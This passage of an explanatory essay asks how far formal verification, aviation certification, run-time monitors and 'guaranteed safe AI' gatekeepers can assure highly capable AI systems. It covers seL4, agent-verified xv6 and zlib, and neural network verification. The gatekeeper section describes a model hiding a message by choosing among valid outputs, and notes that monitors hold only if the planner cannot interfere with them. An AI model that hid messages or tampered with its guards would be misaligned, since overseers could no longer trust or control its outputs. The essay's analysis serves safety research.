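Requirements engineers disagree about how much of this is new. Berry argues that deciding whether an AI system is acceptable will always take engineering judgement, much as it does for any complex system that interacts with the world. For example, if a system narrowly misses one threshold and easily beats the rest, somebody has to decide whether that is good enough. According to Berry, Christian Kästner regards the training data as part of the specification, so that checking with the customer whether the data produce the right behaviour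 is a form of validation. Mona Rahimi and colleagues try to clarify vague terms by listing what each one covers. A "pedestrian" might include people on foot, on scooters and in wheelchairs, and an evaluator can test the system on each group separately. Berry questions how they would derive such a specification, and any such list can leave someone out.

Under these proposals, the evaluator must know a lot about roads, customers and the consequences of failure, but does not need the system's skill at recognising signs. The proposals therefore give little support to the task version of the claim.

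### What aviation regulators will accept

Aviation regulators have decades of experience with written requirements and are now trying to adapt them to machine learning. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why the usual methods fail. Engineers normally trace each part of a program to a requirement, but nobody can say which requirement a particular number inside a neural network serves. Testers also check that their tests have exercised all of a program's code. In a neural network, a single test exercises every neuron to some degree, so a tester can reach 100 per cent coverage while learning almost nothing.

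The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with *learning assurance*, which requires evidence about how developers trained a system as well as how it performs. Developers have to show that their data suit the intended use, test the system on unseen data, and estimate how well its performance will carry over to new conditions. But EASA (2026) acknowledged in a conference paper that it may be difficult to describe a learned system's behaviour fully by breaking high-level requirements down into detailed ones, as engineers do for conventional systems.

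Regulators also limit what the systems may do. Aviation ranks software from level A, where failure could be catastrophic, to level E, where failure has no effect on safety. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation, describes a draft industry standard whose first version is limited to level C and below and covers only systems that learn from labelled examples before they enter service and do not change afterwards. The committee aimed to publish the standard in June 2026, but EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still lists it as a draft, with a target date of 31 December.

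Statistics help explain the caution at the highest levels. Regulators generally want catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. If a system has run for n hours without a failure, an evaluator can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n per hour. Establishing the required rate by testing alone would take some 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure. An evaluator far more intelligent than the system would need just as many hours if it had only test results to go on. This is one reason aviation standards also cover how engineers develop their software.

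In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration has started with individual low-risk projects. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. The pilot can ignore the advice, and the project is classed as level D. The agency and the company agreed in advance on acceptable evidence, including a description of the conditions in which the network would operate.

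General-purpose models fall outside most of this work. EASA proposed detailed rules in November 2025, but Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that they leave generative AI, including chatbots, for a later stage. Ryan's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026) reports that by September 2026 the agency was moving towards requirements for particular areas of aviation. A literature review cited in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026) concluded that no single method, whether mathematical proof, monitoring in operation or design restrictions, is enough at every level of risk.

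EASA's conference paper suggests that an AI tool nobody can fully assess may not need approval if the aviation company using it independently verifies everything it produces. For instance, an airline could let a very capable model propose maintenance schedules as long as a separate check confirmed that each one met every safety rule. If the airline relied on the model's judgement that an inspection was unnecessary, and could not confirm it independently, EASA would expect evidence about the model in proportion to the risk.

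## What can formal verification establish about a highly capable system?

*Formal verification* means proving that a program or design meets a mathematical specification. Unlike a test, which covers one case at a time, a proof covers every case the specification describes. An airline that independently checks every maintenance schedule an AI model proposes could ask for such a proof instead of running tests.

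The airline could try to prove that one schedule obeys every safety rule. It could also prove that a guard program, placed between the model and the aircraft, blocks every schedule that breaks a rule. Or it could try to prove that the model itself will never propose such a schedule.

To check one schedule, the verifier only has to apply the rules. To verify the guard, it has to show that the guard applies them correctly to any schedule, but it can ignore how the model works. A proof about the model has to account for what the model might do with any input, so it generally gets harder as models get larger. The verifier doesn't have to be good at scheduling in any of these cases, but someone has to have written down the right rules.

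### Software that comes with a proof

Much of what AI systems produce is software, and a proof about a program can cover every run. Until recently, such proofs took too much work for ordinary use. *Prediction* (Kleppmann, 2025) gives the example of seL4, the verified core of an operating system. Proving its 8,700 lines of code correct took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work per line of code.

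AI agents have greatly reduced the labor needed for formal verification. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level to verify the xv6* (2026) describes how two researchers directed Claude agents to verify the core of xv6, a small operating system written for teaching. The project took 102 days and cost less than $3,000 in subscriptions, plus the cost of renting computers. The researchers typed 6,058 prompts, most of them short requests, such as asking an agent to finish a particular proof. In the longer prompts, they told an agent which abstraction to use or rejected one it had proposed. Two people working for 102 days is a little over half a person-year, compared with 20 person-years for seL4. These figures are not directly comparable, because the two systems differ in size and in what the researchers proved about them.

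Other projects needed even fewer people. *SafeJIT* (2026) presents a JavaScript engine (the part of a browser that runs the code in web pages) verified down to the machine code. One researcher guided the AI agents that wrote all of the engine and its proofs. In *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon*, Hickey (2026) reports directing agents for five weeks to produce application code, a verified compiler and a processor design that went to a chip manufacturer. Neither project depended on specialised proof-writing systems, and *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) found that general programming agents did better than systems with hand-designed proof strategies.

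A small proof checker, rather than a person, reviewed the proofs in Hickey's project, as with the Riemann hypothesis. Hickey concentrated on what the agents should prove and how to design the system. The evaluator therefore did not need the agents' skill at writing proofs.

Writing the specification can also take less skill than writing the program. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* (De Moura, 2026) suggests using a slow program that is obviously correct as the specification for a fast one. For example, a person could write a program that adds the whole numbers from 1 to n one at a time. An AI system could return the formula n(n + 1)/2 with a proof that the formula and the program always give the same answer. The person can then rely on the formula even if they couldn't have discovered it.

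### Where the proof stops

De Moura, who created Lean, also describes how Claude converted zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that

decompress(compress(data)) = data

for any data smaller than a gigabyte. Lean's developers (2026) later presented a version without that fixed limit.

The theorem guarantees that data compressed with this program and then decompressed will come back unchanged. But it does not require the compressed data to be any smaller, so two programs that returned their input unchanged would also satisfy it. The library's ordinary tests gave evidence that the new version behaved like the old one, which this theorem alone could not do.

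In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kirancodes tried to break the verified library by *fuzzing*, or running it on huge numbers of unusual or damaged inputs. A Claude agent carried out more than 105 million runs without knowing that the code came with proofs. It found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found two bugs outside that code.

One bug was in an unverified part of the library, the code that reads archive files. A 156-byte file could list an enormous size for its contents, and the program would crash trying to reserve that much memory. The other was in Lean's *runtime*, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n was the largest number the computer could represent, the sum wrapped around to 23, as an odometer rolls over to zero, and the program could then write far more data than the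 reserved space could hold. The proofs rested on the assumption that the runtime worked correctly.

The verified code did very well in the test. The bugs show why an evaluator should find out exactly what a proof covers and test the rest.

### Rice's theorem

If an AI system supplies a program without a proof, the evaluator has to analyse the program some other way. By Rice's theorem, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property that some programs have and others lack.

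To see why, suppose a checker could always determine whether a program will delete a file. Take any program Q that contains no command to delete files, and add one at the end. The new program will delete a file if and only if Q finishes, so the checker could determine whether Q finishes. But Turing proved that no algorithm can do this for every program.

Rice's theorem applies to every algorithm, however sophisticated, so an evaluator as capable as the program's author would face the same limit. The theorem therefore does not support the claim that the evaluator must be at least as capable as the system.

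The theorem still allows someone to prove that a particular program is correct, as the xv6 project did, or to build a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". In a discussion of Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Steve Omohundro, a long-standing advocate of formal methods, points out that engineers do not need to verify software in general, because they can design their own systems to be verifiable. Accepting only such systems means rejecting some good ones.

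The theorem also does not apply to a neural network of fixed size that runs for a fixed number of steps, because a computer could in principle try every possible input. In practice there are far too many inputs to try. A picture with 1,000 pixels and 256 brightness levels per pixel can take more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ forms.

### Proofs about a neural network

Verifiers get around this by calculating bounds that hold for a whole range of inputs at once. Many networks consist largely of *ReLU units*. Each adds up its weighted inputs and outputs the total if it is positive, or 0 if it is not. Suppose a unit takes the brightness of two pixels, x and y, and outputs

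max(0, 2x − y − 0.8).

In a photograph of a stop sign, x is 0.5 and y is 0.2, and the verifier must allow for each changing by up to 0.1. The total is smallest when x is 0.4 and y is 0.3, which gives 0.8 − 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.3. It is largest when x is 0.6 and y is 0.1, which gives 1.2 − 0.1 − 0.8 = 0.3. The unit's output therefore lies between 0 and 0.3 for every picture in the range.

The verifier uses these bounds to calculate bounds for the next layer, and continues until it reaches the network's final scores. If "stop sign" still has the highest score in the worst case, no change of that size can make the network misread the sign.

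Simple bounds are often too loose. Suppose x can be anything from −1 to 1, and the next layer adds the outputs of two units, max(0, x) and max(0, −x). Each output can be as high as 1, so the simple bound on their sum is 2. But the two are never positive together, so the sum never exceeds 1. A verifier that has to prove the sum stays below 1.5 can split the range at 0. In each half, one unit always outputs 0, so the bound falls to 1 and the proof succeeds. However, if 30 units each needed a split, there could be more than a billion cases.

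A yearly competition compares verification tools. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that organisers gave 13 tools 3,618 problems. The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) to the 138 million of VGGNet16, an image classifier. One set of problems tested Acas Xu, a family of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 13,000 parameters and five inputs. A typical requirement is that the network must not report "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Other problems concerned malware detection, power systems and whether controllers keep a machine stable.

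The verifier doesn't need to recognise stop signs or fly an aircraft, because the method is mostly arithmetic, but its results do have to be correct. The organisers did not know the right answer to most problems in advance. They gave 10 points for a correct result and deducted 150 for a wrong one. If one tool claimed a proof and another claimed a counterexample, they ran the network on the counterexample to check it. This would not reveal a false proof if no tool found a counterexample. The tool that came second, vibecheck, was largely the work of an AI system, Claude Code, which two researchers used to build it in two months.

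Even the larger results cover very little of what a network does. A proof about a photograph of a stop sign applies only to images almost identical to it, and somebody must already have labelled the photograph correctly. Many verifiers also treat a network's calculations as exact, although computers round them. Ladner and colleagues note that rounding can change the verifier's result in borderline cases.

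Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who develops software-testing tools, argues in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a small language model with a few billion parameters is far too large to verify usefully. Such a model has about 20 times as many parameters as VGGNet16. Even a much faster verifier would need a precise property to prove, and "the model never gives harmful advice" is much harder to express as a range of numbers than "the score for stop sign stays highest".

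### Guards that can take over

Engineers who cannot verify a complex system can verify a simpler one that can override it, an approach called *run-time assurance*. In the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally runs the machine while a monitor checks for danger. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that when the machine is about to break a safety limit, a switch transfers control to a backup that can keep it safe.

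The Boeing 777 uses a version of this idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), a complex controller optimises the aircraft's behaviour over a wide range of conditions. A second controller, based on the control laws of the older 747, keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. The second controller does not need to fly as efficiently as the first.

The monitor has to act while the backup can still prevent an accident. *Certified Control* calls the set of situations from which the backup can always recover the *recovery region*. Suppose a delivery robot moves at no more than 2 metres per second and its brakes slow it by 1 metre per second every second. It needs

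v² / 2a = 2² / (2 × 1) = 2 metres

to stop, where v is its speed and a its rate of braking. If the monitor checks the distance to the nearest obstacle ten times a second, the robot may travel another 0.2 metres between checks. The monitor should therefore apply the brakes whenever an obstacle is within 2.2 metres. This works whether a simple program or a superhuman planner is steering, as long as the planner cannot interfere with the monitor or the brakes.

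The backup controller does not always need its own proof. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces that proof with checks made while the system is running. Before carrying out a command from the main controller, the system checks that the backup would still have a safe way to continue afterwards. If it would not, the system follows the last plan that passed the check. In a simulated case study, this prevented collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft even though the neural networks controlling them sometimes gave unsafe commands.

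Run-time assurance needs a limit that engineers can state and a monitor can measure. Distance to an obstacle meets both conditions, although a sensor that cannot detect glass will let the robot drive into a glass door. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) extends the approach to perception by combining a learned system with a simpler safety system. For a chatbot, by contrast, there is no agreed way to measure how close it is to misleading a customer, or to tell when a backup could no longer undo the harm. A monitor also protects only against the dangers it measures, so the robot could avoid every obstacle and still deliver a patient's medicine to the wrong room.

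### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose a general framework for systems whose safety rests on such proofs instead of on tests alone. It has three parts:

- a *world model*, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain;
- a *safety specification*, which defines the effects that are acceptable;
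- a *verifier*, which supplies a proof that the system meets the specification if the world model is right, or a limit on the probability that it does not.

The world model for the delivery robot would describe the robot's brakes and sensors and how people move in corridors. The specification might require the chance of hitting someone to stay below one in a million per day. The verifier would have to show that the robot's controller meets this requirement.

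Omohundro favours a *gatekeeper*, which lets the AI system act only after the system has supplied a proof that the action is safe. This does not depend on understanding the system's internal workings. Finding the action and the proof may take great ability, but the gatekeeper only has to check the proof.

A correct output could still carry a hidden message. If 1,024 maintenance schedules obey every rule, a model can encode 10 bits by choosing among them. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, suggests in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* that the gatekeeper could also require a proof that the answer is unique. The system could then only give that answer or decline to answer. The airline might ask for the cheapest valid schedule, with a fixed rule for breaking ties. But proving that no valid schedule is cheaper may be far harder than proving that a schedule obeys the rules.

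The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has been funding work on the idea since 2024, through a programme whose plans have changed a good deal. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), the programme's director, David Dalrymple, explained that it would stop funding specialised AI for the purpose because general models were likely to gain the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's thesis of May 2026, reports that £18 million had moved to tools for modelling and proof, and that an international agreement to deploy powerful AI only behind gatekeepers had become less likely.

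The programme now focuses first on cybersecurity, and Dalrymple named a verified firewall as the leading candidate for a demonstration. Ammann notes that in an earlier American military programme, verified software, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems such as a crewed helicopter. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page lists a project at Oxford on certifying AI agents that act in the world. So far, the strongest results are for software and other well-defined systems, and nobody has produced a comparable guarantee for the general behaviour of a frontier model.

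### Who checks the world model?

Hatfield-Dodds objects that the proposal does not solve the safety problem because "you've just moved it around a bit". Somebody still has to show that the world model matches the world and that the specification covers what matters. If this takes as much understanding as judging the AI system directly, a simple proof checker helps little.

Dickson makes a similar argument using the rover Perseverance, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used formal verification to show that the lander's software was free of certain design faults. They did not prove that the rover would land safely, which also depended on the hardware and conditions on Mars. According to figures Dickson cites, about half of Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for about a fifth of the risk. If so, perfect software would reduce the failure rate only from about 50 to 40 per cent.

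Living things are harder to model than spacecraft. Dickson considers a proof that a DNA-making machine will never produce anything harmful. Predicting exactly how a new virus affects a person would require simulating trillions of cells for years. A leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell.

Ammann replies that a model can support a guarantee without being exact, as long as its errors overstate the danger. If nobody knows how wet the robot's floor will be, the model can assume the worst case, in which the brakes are half as effective and the robot needs 4 metres to stop instead of 2. A guard that allows for this will be safe on dry floors too. But it may also keep the robot out of a narrow corridor where it would usually have been safe.

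Ammann applies the same reasoning to DNA. A model could check whether any of a virus's proteins might let it enter human cells, and reject the virus if so, without simulating a whole body. This would err on the safe side, blocking some useful gene therapies too, but only for the kinds of harm that somebody has considered. Dickson points out that DNA might also do harm if someone inserted it directly into a cell. Omohundro's version avoids much of this difficulty by letting the machine make only sequences on an approved list. A program can enforce the list without a model of biology, but experts have to write the list, and nobody could use the machine to make a new medicine until they had approved it.

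Dalrymple and colleagues also propose including the model's own uncertainty in the guarantee. If a plan is provably safe according to the model, and the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, the plan will be safe for n steps with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

If ε is one in 1,000, this is about 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000. Ammann therefore suggests guarantees that cover a short period, after which the system must pass another check or switch to a safe mode. This helps if the system can stop safely, as the robot can. The evaluator also has to know ε, which is difficult if a powerful AI system creates new situations.

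The proponents also argue that any method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that their method at least lets people inspect them. This is an advantage over a test whose assumptions nobody has written down, but it does not make the assumptions true. They add that if an AI system can plan reliably enough to be dangerous, a sufficiently accurate model of the world must be possible. This argument is less convincing, because an attacker needs to understand only one plan that works, while a guarantee has to cover every plan the system might try. The system's own model of the world might also exist only in a form that people cannot read.

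One participant in the discussion of Dickson's essay gives an example from software, where exact models are easiest to build. Suppose an evaluator wants to prove that a program will never trigger an unknown flaw in some other computer on the internet. Each message the program sends may look harmless, but the proof would need a model of the other computer that includes a flaw nobody has found. A stronger evaluator might find the flaw and add it to the model, so the evaluator's ability matters here, even though the proof checker needs very little ability.

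Ammann accepts that the approach does not suit chatbots, because natural language is too open-ended. He recommends it for areas that science already describes well, such as electrical grids and supply chains. A grid operator could allow an AI system to submit generator schedules in a fixed format but not to communicate with staff in any other way. The operator would then need a model of the power lines and generators, but not of everything the system might persuade people to do.
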